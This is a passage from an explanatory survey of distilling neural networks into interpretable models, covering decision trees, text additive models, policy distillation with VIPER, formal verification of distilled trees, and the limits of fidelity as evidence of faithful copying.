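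Monke and colleagues acknowledge that these trees may be too complex to understand, so they suggest summarising them by what each feature contributes to the leaf's formula. For the applicant with income 5 and debt 2, the formula is 2 × income − 5 × debt + 1, so income contributes +10 and debt −10. These numbers come directly from the network's weights, whereas LIME can only estimate them. But they apply only within one region. If the applicant's debt rises to 3, unit A switches off and income no longer has any effect. To describe the whole network, Monke and colleagues average the contributions over regions, counting each equally, so a region with one training example has as much influence as one with a thousand.

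### Finding the smallest tree

An exact tree can also be larger than necessary. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a network with a single hidden unit gives three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and max(0, x), and picks the action with the highest score. Their algorithm tests whether x is above 0 and then whether it is above 0.001, which makes three leaves. Two of the leaves give the same action, so the second test alone is enough.

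That redundancy is easy to see, but finding the smallest equivalent tree is hard in general. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) credits Zantema and Bodlaender with showing that it is *NP-hard*, even when starting from a decision tree. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. Sieling later showed that even getting close to the smallest size is NP-hard. The 2023 paper gives a new proof of Sieling's result by turning a graph (points joined by lines) into a yes-or-no function that has a small tree only if a small set of the points touches every line. Finding such a set is known to be NP-hard, so finding the tree must be hard too.

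The paper's main result is that finding a small tree is NP-hard even for algorithms that, like TREPAN, can query the label of any input. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that the problem remains NP-hard when the tree can be larger than necessary by any constant factor, such as 100, and only has to agree with the function on most inputs.

These results apply to the worst case, and a particular bank's network may be much easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that NP-hard problems are not necessarily intractable in practice. Since the early 2000s, better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one broad class of these problems between a thousand and a million times faster. The hardness results still rule out a guarantee that querying the network will efficiently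 find a small tree whenever one exists.

### Using the hidden units

An algorithm that only asks questions ignores the inside of the network, which its owner can inspect. Boix-Adserà studied how much this extra information helps, and began by defining *PAC-distillation*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The algorithm receives the teacher f itself, including its weights, and random inputs from a distribution D. It returns a student g from a chosen class, such as trees with at most s nodes. It succeeds if, for every teacher in the source class and every D,

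P[error(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where error(g) is the share of inputs on which g and f disagree. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs must produce a student that agrees with the teacher on at least 99% of inputs. The definition follows Valiant's *PAC-learning*, in which the algorithm gets only labelled examples. Distillation can't be harder than learning in this sense, because an algorithm that has the teacher can always label the examples itself.

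Extracting a function from a trained network can be much easier than learning it from data. Suppose the function depends on only five of 100 yes-or-no features. Researchers conjecture that learning such a function from noisy examples takes on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, operations. An algorithm that can query a trained network can start with two inputs that produce different outputs and change half of the features in which they differ. The network's output on the new input narrows the search to one half, and repeating this step finds a relevant feature in about seven queries. Once the algorithm has found all five, it can recover the complete function by querying the network on each of the 32 combinations of their values.

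For trees, Boix-Adserà also uses the hidden units. Each node of a tree corresponds to a combination of conditions, such as "debt is not high and income is high". The *linear representation property* requires that for every such combination g in the tree there are weights w, with a length of at most τ, such that

w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x,

where φ(x) lists the activations of all the hidden units. Some weighted sum of the hidden units is then 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 if they don't.

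The algorithm starts with single conditions, such as the 200 that 100 yes-or-no features give. For each one, it fits a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations that should reproduce the condition, and drops the condition if the fit is poor. It then adds a second condition to each remaining one, tests the combinations in the same way, and continues down to the depth of the tree. The number of combinations stays manageable because, as Boix-Adserà proves, a network with bounded activations can represent only a limited number of them with weights of bounded length. Finally, the algorithm uses dynamic programming to find the tree that agrees best with the network among those it can build from the remaining conditions and combinations.

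Unlike a greedy algorithm, this one can find a rule that approves a loan when exactly one of two conditions holds, because the probes keep any condition the network represents, even one that barely predicts the answer by itself.

The theorem applies when the network computes a tree with s nodes and depth r, and has the linear representation property for that tree. If every combination of yes-or-no features is equally likely, the algorithm finds a tree of the same size in time polynomial in s, τ, 1/ε, the number of features, and the number and size of the activations. For any other distribution, the time also grows with 2^r. This factor is manageable at depth 5, where it is 32, but not at depth 30, where it is over a billion. The theorem also doesn't help with parity, because the tree for parity has an enormous number of nodes, s.

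When all inputs are equally likely, the improvement over algorithms that query the network is modest. The best earlier one takes time proportional to roughly d² (for d features) times s raised to an exponent that grows very slowly with s. For other distributions, earlier algorithms take about d^(log s) time, so the gain is larger as long as the tree is shallow.

Boix-Adserà tested whether trained networks have the required property, using five random trees over 100 yes-or-no features at each depth from 2 to 5. A network learned each tree from 100,000 random examples, or a million at depth 5. The algorithm then tried to recover the tree from the network, keeping only a fixed number of the best combinations at each level.

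| Depth | Combinations kept per level | Agreement for the five trees | Average number of probes | Possible probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% for all five | 2,141 | 20,001 |
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 18,341 | 1.3 million |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 93,519 | 64 million |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 7,930 | 2.5 billion |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four, 97% for one | 539,362 | 2.5 billion |

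At depth 5, the algorithm recovered nearly everything using about one in 4,600 of the possible probes, so the hidden units must contain a lot of information about the tree. But these networks were trained on data generated by a small tree, with independent features. A network trained on real loans may not compute anything close to a small tree, and even if it does, its hidden units may not represent the right combinations.

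The number of inputs is less of an obstacle than computing time. Boix-Adserà shows that if the class of students contains a match for every teacher, a number of random inputs proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough, however many possible students there are. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is on the order of 300 inputs. When even the best student is imperfect, as a small tree usually is, finding a student nearly as good as the best can take far more inputs, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

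### Training the network to suit a small tree

If no small tree matches a network, one can train a different network. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, proposed *tree regularisation*, which penalises a network during training if only a large tree can mimic it. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ · Ω(W),

where W stands for the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute Ω(W), they fit an ordinary decision tree to the network's current yes-or-no predictions, prune it, and take the average number of tests that an input passes through. In the bank's tree from the first section, applicants with debt above 3 pass one test and everyone else passes two. If 20% of applicants have debt above 3, Ω is 1.8.

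Fitting a tree is not a smooth operation, so Ω has no usable gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small second network to predict Ω from W, and use the gradient of that prediction. They train this second network on the main network's weights from recent rounds of training, each set paired with its true path length, along with some randomly chosen weights.

They first tried the method on a two-feature problem with a parabolic boundary. With a strong penalty, the network's own boundary turned into horizontal and vertical lines. A tree can copy such a boundary easily, but the staircase error remains because the network now makes it too.

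The main experiments used recurrent networks, which process sequences such as hourly measurements from a patient. On an artificial task, the regularised network reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path length of 10, while networks trained with ordinary penalties on the size of the weights needed trees with path lengths over 25 to reach the same AUC. On data from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, the regularised network's AUC at path lengths between 2 and 10 was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with the ordinary penalties. Decision trees trained directly on the data were usually less accurate at the same path length.

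These comparisons pair the network's accuracy with the tree's size, but the two models still give different predictions fairly often, even after training that encouraged the network to behave like a small tree. The tree matched the network on 81% of test predictions for death in hospital among the sepsis patients, 90% for the need for mechanical ventilation, and 85% in a speech-recognition task. Across all 12 tasks, agreement was between 81% and 93%.

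When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on the artificial task with a strong penalty, seven of ten runs from different random starting weights produced trees with exactly the same structure, and the rest produced similar trees. A sepsis specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some young patients with it. These predictions led to hypotheses about factors missing from the data. But the tree and the network agreed on 81% of predictions, so anyone investigating such a branch should first check that the network makes the same predictions.

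A single tree may still fit poorly if the network has to treat different kinds of input differently. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) addresses this by dividing the inputs into regions that people define in advance and training the network to resemble a separate small tree in each. There are more trees to read, but each one only has to match the network within its own region.

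## Images, text and control policies

Most of the trees and additive models described so far used features that already had a meaning, such as income, debt or blood oxygen. An image is a grid of pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself. Frosst and Hinton's filters weigh all the pixels at once, which worked fairly well on MNIST, where every digit is centred and about the same size. In ordinary photographs, a cat can appear anywhere, at any size and from any angle, so a fixed filter can't match every case. Single words are also unreliable features, since "good" means something else after "not". Researchers therefore usually use a network to turn the image or text into more useful features, and build the simple model on those.

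### A tree on top of a network

In an image classifier, all the layers except the last turn the picture into a list of numbers x, the learned features. The last layer has a list of weights w_k for each class k, and gives that class the score w_k · x. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021) keep the earlier layers and run the last one as a tree. They call the result a *neural-backed decision tree*.

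The weights determine the shape of the tree. If two classes have similar weights, the same features count in favour of both, so their images probably look alike. The algorithm scales each class's weights to the same length, then repeatedly joins the two closest classes or groups until one group is left. Every class has its own leaf, and each node above has the average weights of all the classes below it.

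Here is a made-up example with two features and an image for which x = (2, 1).

| Class or group | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 |
| Dog | (1, 0) | 2.0 |
| Car | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.0 |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | −2.0 |
| Cat and dog | (0.9, 0.3) | 2.1 |
| Car and truck | (−0.9, 0.3) | −1.5 |

At each node, a softmax turns the branch scores into probabilities. The root gives "cat and dog" a probability of 0.97, and the node below gives "cat" 0.55. As in Frosst and Hinton's tree, the answer is the leaf with the highest path probability, which is "cat" at 0.54, with "dog" at 0.44. The probability is high for the group but close to even for the animal. Wan and colleagues searched ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for images with this mixture of confident and uncertain decisions. About half of the images they show contain two objects that could each plausibly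 be the label.

Ordinary training separates the classes but not the groups, so Wan and colleagues added a second loss that compares the tree's path probabilities with the true label. This raised the tree's accuracy from 61.93% to 77.09% on CIFAR100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Because the tree learns from the true labels, it isn't distilled in the strict sense, although it takes its structure and features from the network.

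The table gives accuracy for a network called ResNet18. The last column is for an ordinary decision tree grown on the same network's features.

| Dataset | Original network | Network trained with the tree loss | Neural-backed tree | Ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 94.97% | not reported | 94.82% | 93.97% |
| CIFAR100 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% | 64.45% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% | 52.09% |

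The neural-backed tree slightly outperforms the original network on two datasets, but the second column shows that most of the gain comes from the extra loss. With that loss and its normal last layer, the network does about as well as the tree on CIFAR100 and 2.3 points better on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, with a stronger network, the tree reached 76.60% and the original network 77.23%. The neural-backed tree still loses far less accuracy than Frosst and Hinton's tree did on much easier images.

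### What the nodes mean

The weights don't include names for the groups, so Wan and colleagues took names from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. They named each node with the most specific term that covers all the classes below it, such as "mammal" for a node above "cat" and "dog". This fails when the network groups classes by appearance or setting. For example, it might group fish with boats because both are found in water, but WordNet has no noun for things found in water.

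A name might also fit the training classes without describing what the node responds to. To check, Wan and colleagues used classes absent from the training data. CIFAR10 has no turtles, so if a node separates animals from vehicles, it should send pictures of turtles to the animal side. Across 71 such classes, the node chose the correct side for 74.79% of images, while the original network's answer was on the correct side for 66.08%.

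The names are therefore informative but only roughly right. The node sends a quarter of new animals and vehicles to the wrong side, so it has learned something other than the general difference between the two, perhaps partly the background. At a lower node that separates carnivores from hoofed animals, the tree scored 67.78% and the network 51.37%. This comparison favours the tree, because the node has to pick one of the two groups while the network can pick any of the ten classes.

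Wan and colleagues also tested whether the paths help people catch mistakes. They showed people three images, one of them misclassified, with an explanation for each but not the model's final prediction. People found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses when they saw the tree's decisions, and in 87 of 600 when they saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affected the prediction. Guessing would find about 200, so the tree's paths helped only a little, and the saliency maps seem to have misled people. One reason the paths didn't help more is that about 37% of the tree's errors happen at the last decision, which the survey hid.

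In another survey, which used heavily blurred images, people agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%, although each was right on 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues present this as improved trust, but it could equally be a warning, since people often followed the tree when it was wrong.

The larger limitation is that the tree explains only the last step. The layers that compute x still have millions of weights and are no easier to read. If the network recognises cats by the sofas they sit on, the path will still be "animal, mammal, cat", which doesn't reveal the reliance on sofas.

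### Phrases scored by a language model

With text, the network can sometimes be removed after training. An ordinary additive model for text has a separate coefficient for each phrase. Longer phrases such as "not very good" capture more meaning, but there are too many of them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and in one dataset of financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data appear only once.

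Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, get around this with a language model. Their method, *Aug-GAM*, passes each phrase separately through the language model BERT, which turns it into a list of numbers φ, its *embedding*. Training then fits one list of weights w for all phrases:

score = constant + Σ_i w · φ(phrase i).

Phrases with similar embeddings get similar coefficients, so the model can handle rare phrases and even unseen ones. After training, Singh and colleagues compute w · φ once for each phrase and store the results in a dictionary. A prediction then only requires looking up the phrases and adding their coefficients.

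| Dataset | Aug-GAM | Additive model without BERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 92.8% | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 81.6% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 86.9% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.5% | 89.0% | 93.6% |

Aug-GAM closes about half of the gap to BERT on three of the datasets, but only about a tenth on the tweets. The remaining gap is presumably due to words that change each other's meaning from further apart. Singh and colleagues also used Aug-GAM for the half of cases where it was most confident and BERT for the rest. This lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average.

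The coefficients mostly make sense. On SST2, their rank correlation with people's ratings of the same phrases was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for a model without BERT. For three-word phrases that the model hadn't trained on, it was 0.71. Nobody can explain why BERT gave a phrase its embedding, but a reader can check the complete calculation for a sentence because BERT is no longer used in the decision. Reading the whole model is much harder, because the tweets alone contain about 200,000 different three-word phrases.

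Singh and colleagues' *Aug-Tree* uses a language model to improve the tests in a decision tree. The usual algorithm first picks a phrase, such as "good". GPT-3 then suggests 100 similar phrases, and the algorithm drops any that make the test worse. The final test might be whether a review contains "good", "fine", "solid" or "satisfactory". Three PhD students rated how well the added phrases matched the original. Their average scores were 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. The trees were less accurate than the additive models.

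Other methods still use the language model when making predictions. Northeastern University's *CHiLL* page describes a system in which experts write questions about a patient's clinical notes, a language model answers them, and a linear model uses the answers as features. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* combines symbolic decision rules with language-model modules that turn raw input into concepts expressed in words. How the language model arrives at each answer remains unexplained, but a doctor can check an answer about a patient's history against the notes, which is impossible with an unnamed feature in an image network.

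### What people have distilled from language models

By late 2026, researchers had also distilled language models into trees for narrow tasks. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) does this for tabular data with few labelled examples. The language model proposes individual rules from its general knowledge, and a statistical procedure arranges them into a tree. Asking the model for a whole tree at once often gave unstable results. The method depends on the model having some information about the subject, and the tree inherits the model's biases.

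*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) builds a decision tree while a language model supervises a running system, reading reports on its state and choosing how to recover from problems. The tree starts with short rules and adds a test only when the language model contradicts an existing rule. The tree can use a rule on its own only after the rule has been confirmed in more than one episode, and all other cases still go to the language model. The tree therefore only has to cover the cases it has learned well, and people can print it out and audit it.

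These students copy a language model's judgement on one task with a short list of input features and a fixed set of answers. That is very different from copying the model's ability to write or hold a conversation.

A black-box model can also be distilled into a language model. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter language model to reproduce a black-box model's estimates about individual students and explain them in ordinary language. When the black-box model's signal was accurate, the language model's estimates correlated with the true effects at over 0.9. But its explanations were just as well written when the signal was poor, so a reader can't judge whether an estimate is right by how well its explanation is written.

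A *replacement model* is another kind of student, meant to copy a language model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers replaced the blocks of hidden units in an 18-layer model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a trained substitute in which only a few features are active at a time and many have a recognisable meaning. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, the largest version agreed with the original's most likely next word or word fragment on 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a small model, using a different transcoder and a narrow set of prompts. To study one prompt, researchers use a *local* replacement model, which matches the original exactly, but only because it includes correction terms for whatever the transcoder misses (*Feature Superposition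 in Neural Networks*, 2026). Even a replacement model that matches the original's outputs well may not follow the same steps. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows in a toy model that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of single steps that gives the same answers.

### When one decision leads to the next

In a game or a control problem, each action affects the situation for the next decision, whereas a bank's decision about one applicant doesn't change who applies next. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in every situation, or *state*. *Reinforcement learning* trains a network to find a good policy by trial and error, rewarding it for good results.

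The obvious way to distil a policy is to record the network in action and fit a tree to its choices. But when the tree makes a mistake, it may end up in a state the network never visited, such as a car halfway off the road. The tree has no training examples there, so it is likely to make another mistake. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound on the damage:

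student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + T² × ε,

where T is the number of steps, ε is the student's error rate on the states the teacher visits, and each step costs at most 1. One factor of T is there because a mistake can happen at any step, and the other because it can spoil all the steps that follow. With 200 steps, a tree that is right 99.9% of the time could still lose up to 40 points out of 200. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound.

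Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this by collecting data where the student goes. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the network, and record the states it visits and the action it takes in each.
2. Fit a decision tree to the records with CART.
3. Run the tree. For every state it reaches, record the action the network would have taken.
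4. Add these to the earlier records and fit a new tree to all of them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the tree that performs best.

If the tree drifts off the road, the next round of training includes examples of how to get back. This part of the method comes from an earlier algorithm, DAgger. As in TREPAN, the network acts as an oracle, but here the tree's own behaviour determines which inputs the network labels.

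### Weighting costly mistakes

VIPER's own addition is to give more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. Many reinforcement-learning networks estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward for taking action a in state s and then following the network's policy. V(s) is the same total when the first action is also the network's choice. VIPER samples each recorded state in proportion to

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

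which is the loss from taking the worst possible action there.

For example, a cart has to move left or right to keep a pole balanced, and the network predicts that the correct move will earn 100 more points in either of two states. A wrong move lowers that prediction to 99 if the pole is nearly upright, because the mistake is easy to correct, and to 0 if the pole is about to fall. The states are weighted by the points lost, 1 and 100, so the second appears 100 times as often in the training data, and the tree's tests are chosen mainly to get that decision right.

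Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial problem to show how misleading plain agreement with the teacher can be. The teacher walks left along a corridor and takes a door just before the end, which earns the full reward. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher at every step except one, but it misses the door and gets no reward. A student that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but finds another exit with nearly the same reward as the door. The first student has higher fidelity, although the second is far more useful.

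VIPER's weights are still crude because they apply to whole states, not individual actions. If two of three actions are equally good and the third is disastrous, the state gets a high weight. Training then gives heavy weight to copying which of the two good actions the network chose, although the choice makes no difference. Li and colleagues avoid this by giving each action its own penalty. They also object that VIPER adds states the network may never encounter, and that these states affect the tree's structure. Adding them helps if the tree is going to replace the network, because the tree will encounter them. If the tree only has to explain the network, the tests that result from these states describe behaviour that never occurs.

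Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for a more general version of the algorithm, but the proof requires a kind of loss function that trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic for trees. It worked well on the video game Pong, with the state described by a few numbers such as the ball's position and speed. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score of 21 had 769 nodes, while the smallest from DAgger had 7,967. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees aren't the best possible for their size. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended the method to several agents that act together.

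### How large the trees are

Some tasks need much larger trees than others. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks for ten standard tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, fitting the trees to each network's recorded actions. The table shows some of their results alongside VIPER's.

| Task | Study | Tree size | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
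|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while moving right | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walking (Walker2d) | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |
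| Landing a spacecraft | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |

A tree with a single test can balance the pole. Simulated running and walking require smooth, coordinated forces at several joints. A tree can only copy these in steps, and with 1,024 leaves it preserved only about half of the network's reward. The tree for landing a spacecraft did better than the network it was trained to copy, and Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted.

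Ringer and Tokic then tried to make the trees smaller. Their method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, removes the least-visited ones, and runs it again. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the nodes and tries removing fewer. This check is necessary because a rarely visited node may contain the one decision that prevents a crash. On a version of the landing task with continuous controls, the tree scored 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116 leaves and 206.4 with 32 leaves. The scores vary so much between runs, with standard deviations of about 90 to 160, that the rise from 137.9 to 206.4 may be partly luck. But a person could study a tree with 32 leaves. Ringer and Tokic measured only the number of leaves and didn't test readers, whereas a 2026 study with the game MsPacman did.

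Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a more practical policy, a network that controls a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network chooses among 219 actions, most of which change how equipment is connected inside a substation. They trained a decision tree on the network's choices, recorded only when at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree has depth 18 and 100 leaves. It chooses the network's top action in 78.3% of test states and one of the network's top three in 99.9%.

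Although the tree disagreed with the network on more than a fifth of decisions, it performed better. In 100 simulated three-week periods, it kept the grid running to the end 59 times, compared with 37 for the network and three for a controller that took no action. Dmitruka and Freivalds think this is because the network hadn't finished training and sometimes chose poor actions at random, while the tree always takes the action it ranks highest.

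The tree is simpler than its depth suggests, because one leaf near the top covers 89.6% of the samples and always reconfigures the same substation. A controller that always took that action would have been a useful baseline, but the only simple baseline was doing nothing. The tree and the network also seem to rely on different inputs, the network mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded and the tree mainly on how the equipment is currently connected. This makes the tree a poor explanation of the network, though it may still be a good replacement. In one simulation, however, the tree briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit.

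### Trees for a machine to check

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of their behavior. They distilled a network that plays a simplified Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. In this version of the game, the ball bounces off the walls and a paddle at the bottom. Each path through the tree is a list of linear inequalities, and so are the rules for how the ball and paddle move, so a program called Z3 can search for any starting position from which the paddle misses the ball. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, the paddle will never miss it, because the same argument applies again after each return.

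The tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, and found that a slightly longer paddle also worked. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network didn't have this fault, though it may have had others that nobody could find. The proof covers only the tree, so it is a reason to use the tree instead of the network.

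For the pole-balancing task, the proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a simplified version of the physics. But checking a tree is much faster than checking a network. For Pong, calculating how far a state could change before the tree chose a different action took under three seconds. A leading tool for networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states, and did not finish within an hour on a fifth.

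Since only a program has to process the whole tree, the tree can be far too large for people to read. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained networks to control five simulated drones that exchange messages while they look for targets on a grid. They distilled each drone's policy into a tree with about 1,800 inner nodes, which agreed with the network on 97.9% of decisions. This level of agreement depended on 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw observations, agreement was only 78.2%.

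They translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a system with random elements. PRISM checked 18 requirements in 52 minutes, and the trees met 16 of them, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The trees failed the other two requirements because the drones caught all three targets too rarely and didn't divide up their roles enough.

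It is less certain that these results also apply to the networks. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's probability of a bad event is at most the tree's probability plus the number of steps times the disagreement rate. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the second term alone is 4.2, so the bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. They therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. The other two safety measures they compared also differed between trees and networks by at most 0.6 percentage points. The match is this close partly because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were near each other. The simulations are good evidence that the results apply to the networks under the conditions simulated, but they don't prove it.

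Even for the trees, the collision figure isn't a strict upper limit. PRISM checked two drones at a time, using estimates from earlier runs for the behaviour of the others, and Farooq and Iqbal then added up the risks for all pairs. They put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, which could add up to 1.68 points for the 21 pairs among seven drones. Adding that to the estimated risk of 0.41% for seven drones gives a worst case of about 2.1%, twice the limit, although Farooq and Iqbal write that the total would still be well below 1%.

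For people who want to inspect the trees, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting only the paths that lead to leaves where collisions are likely. These smaller trees have 8 to 15 nodes.

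## Testing the copy: agreement and stability

The drone trees agreed with their networks on 97.9% of decisions. This suggests a close copy, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the two models would have agreed anyway and on the inputs used to compare them.

### What two error rates imply

Suppose a teacher is wrong on a share e_T of some labelled cases, and its student is wrong on a share e_S of the same cases. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree on more than e_T + e_S of the cases. If the student makes more errors than the teacher, its extra errors must fall on cases the teacher gets right, and all of those are disagreements. Therefore

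|e_S − e_T| ≤ disagreement ≤ e_S + e_T.

Disagreement is lowest when the student repeats all the teacher's errors with the same wrong answers, and highest when they have no errors in common. The limits given earlier for Frosst and Hinton's MNIST tree come from this formula, which also applies to their Letter tree.

| Dataset | Teacher's error | Tree's error | Disagreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
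| MNIST | 0.79% | 3.24% | 2.45% to 4.03% | 96.0% to 97.6% |
| Letter | 4.1% | 19.0% | 14.9% to 23.1% | 76.9% to 85.1% |

So even at best, the Letter tree's prediction differs from its teacher's for about one letter in seven. On MNIST, at least 245 of the tree's 324 errors per 10,000 images are on digits that the network classifies correctly. Someone who studied the tree to learn where the network fails would mostly find errors that the network doesn't make.

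The MNIST row also shows why a fidelity figure can mislead on its own. Any two models with these error rates agree on at least 96.0% of the images, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.9921 × 0.9676 of the images, which is also 96.0%. A fidelity of 96% would therefore be no evidence of copying. Only the 1.6 points above 96% can show whether the tree has picked up the network's mistakes.

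The problem is worse when one answer is much more common than the others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict who passes the bar exam while keeping its pass rates nearly equal across racial groups. It predicted a pass for over 99% of people. A single-leaf tree that always predicts "pass" would therefore have a fidelity above 99% to that network, but we would learn nothing from it.

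### Which cases the average covers

A student can have high fidelity on one set of inputs and low fidelity on another, as the bank's tree did with real and made-up applicants. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that narrowing the range of inputs a student has to cover eases the trade-off between its fidelity and its complexity. A small tree that covers only applicants under 30 may therefore have higher fidelity than a large tree that covers all applicants, without being a better model.

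Within one set of inputs, the student's fidelity can be much lower for one group than it is on average. Cynthia Rudin, a critic of explaining black boxes in this way, has pointed out that an explanation with imperfect fidelity must be wrong for some inputs. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether such explanations are wrong more often for some groups of people than for others. They trained networks on four datasets, fitted decision trees and additive models to the networks' predictions, and compared fidelity across groups defined by sex or race. None of the models used group membership as an input.

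On the bar exam data, the lowest fidelity for any racial group was 13.5 points below average for the additive student and 11.5 points below for the tree. On the other three datasets, which cover income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the largest shortfall was 1.2 points. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority, so one can't guess in advance which group it will be. Giving every group equal weight in the tree's training data did not reliably close the gap.

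This matters most when people use the student to check the teacher for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

student's gap = teacher's gap + (average difference in group 1 − average difference in group 2),

where "gap" means the difference in approval rates between the groups, and "difference" means the student's output minus the teacher's. Suppose the bank's network approves 60% of men and 50% of women. A tree makes the same decisions about men but approves an extra 7% of women. If half of the applicants are women, the tree's fidelity is 96.5%, yet it shows a gap of three points where the network has one of ten. A bank that wanted to hide the gap could choose such a tree on purpose.

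### The same answers for different reasons

The bank's tree could agree with the network on every past loan by using income where the network used district, but the agreement lasts only as long as the two features go together. Suppose that in a hospital's records, every patient with a certain diagnosis takes a certain drug, and nobody else takes it. If the network predicts high risk for patients who take the drug, and the tree predicts high risk for patients who have the diagnosis, they agree on every patient in the records.

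Then the hospital stops prescribing the drug to some of these patients. The network now predicts low risk for them, while the tree still predicts high risk. If the drug and the diagnosis each apply to half of all patients and have a correlation of ρ, the tree's fidelity is (1 + ρ)/2. Fidelity is 100% when ρ is 1, 90% when ρ is 0.8, and 50%, which is chance level, when ρ is 0.

The tree can also mislead people before anything changes. A doctor who used it to check whether taking a patient off the drug would change the network's prediction would wrongly conclude that it would not.

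The drug example shows that a tree can match a model's outputs without matching its computation, contrary to Bastani and colleagues' claim that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model". Their convergence proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that no two tests tie for best, and the drug and the diagnosis tie exactly. Adding made-up patients who have the diagnosis but not the drug would break the tie and reveal what the network uses, with the usual drawback that the tree is fitted to inputs that never occur.

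In an experiment reported in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a five-layer network on 5,000 artificial examples, explained it by several methods, and then changed the correlations between the inputs. Fidelity fell most for MUSE, which describes a network with if-then rules, followed by LIME and by SHAP, which uses Shapley values. It fell by less than 10% for ROPE, which the researchers designed to withstand such shifts. They had assigned the labels at random, so the network had only noise to learn. It is unclear how large the drop would be for a network that had learned a real pattern.

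### A faithful student that predicts badly

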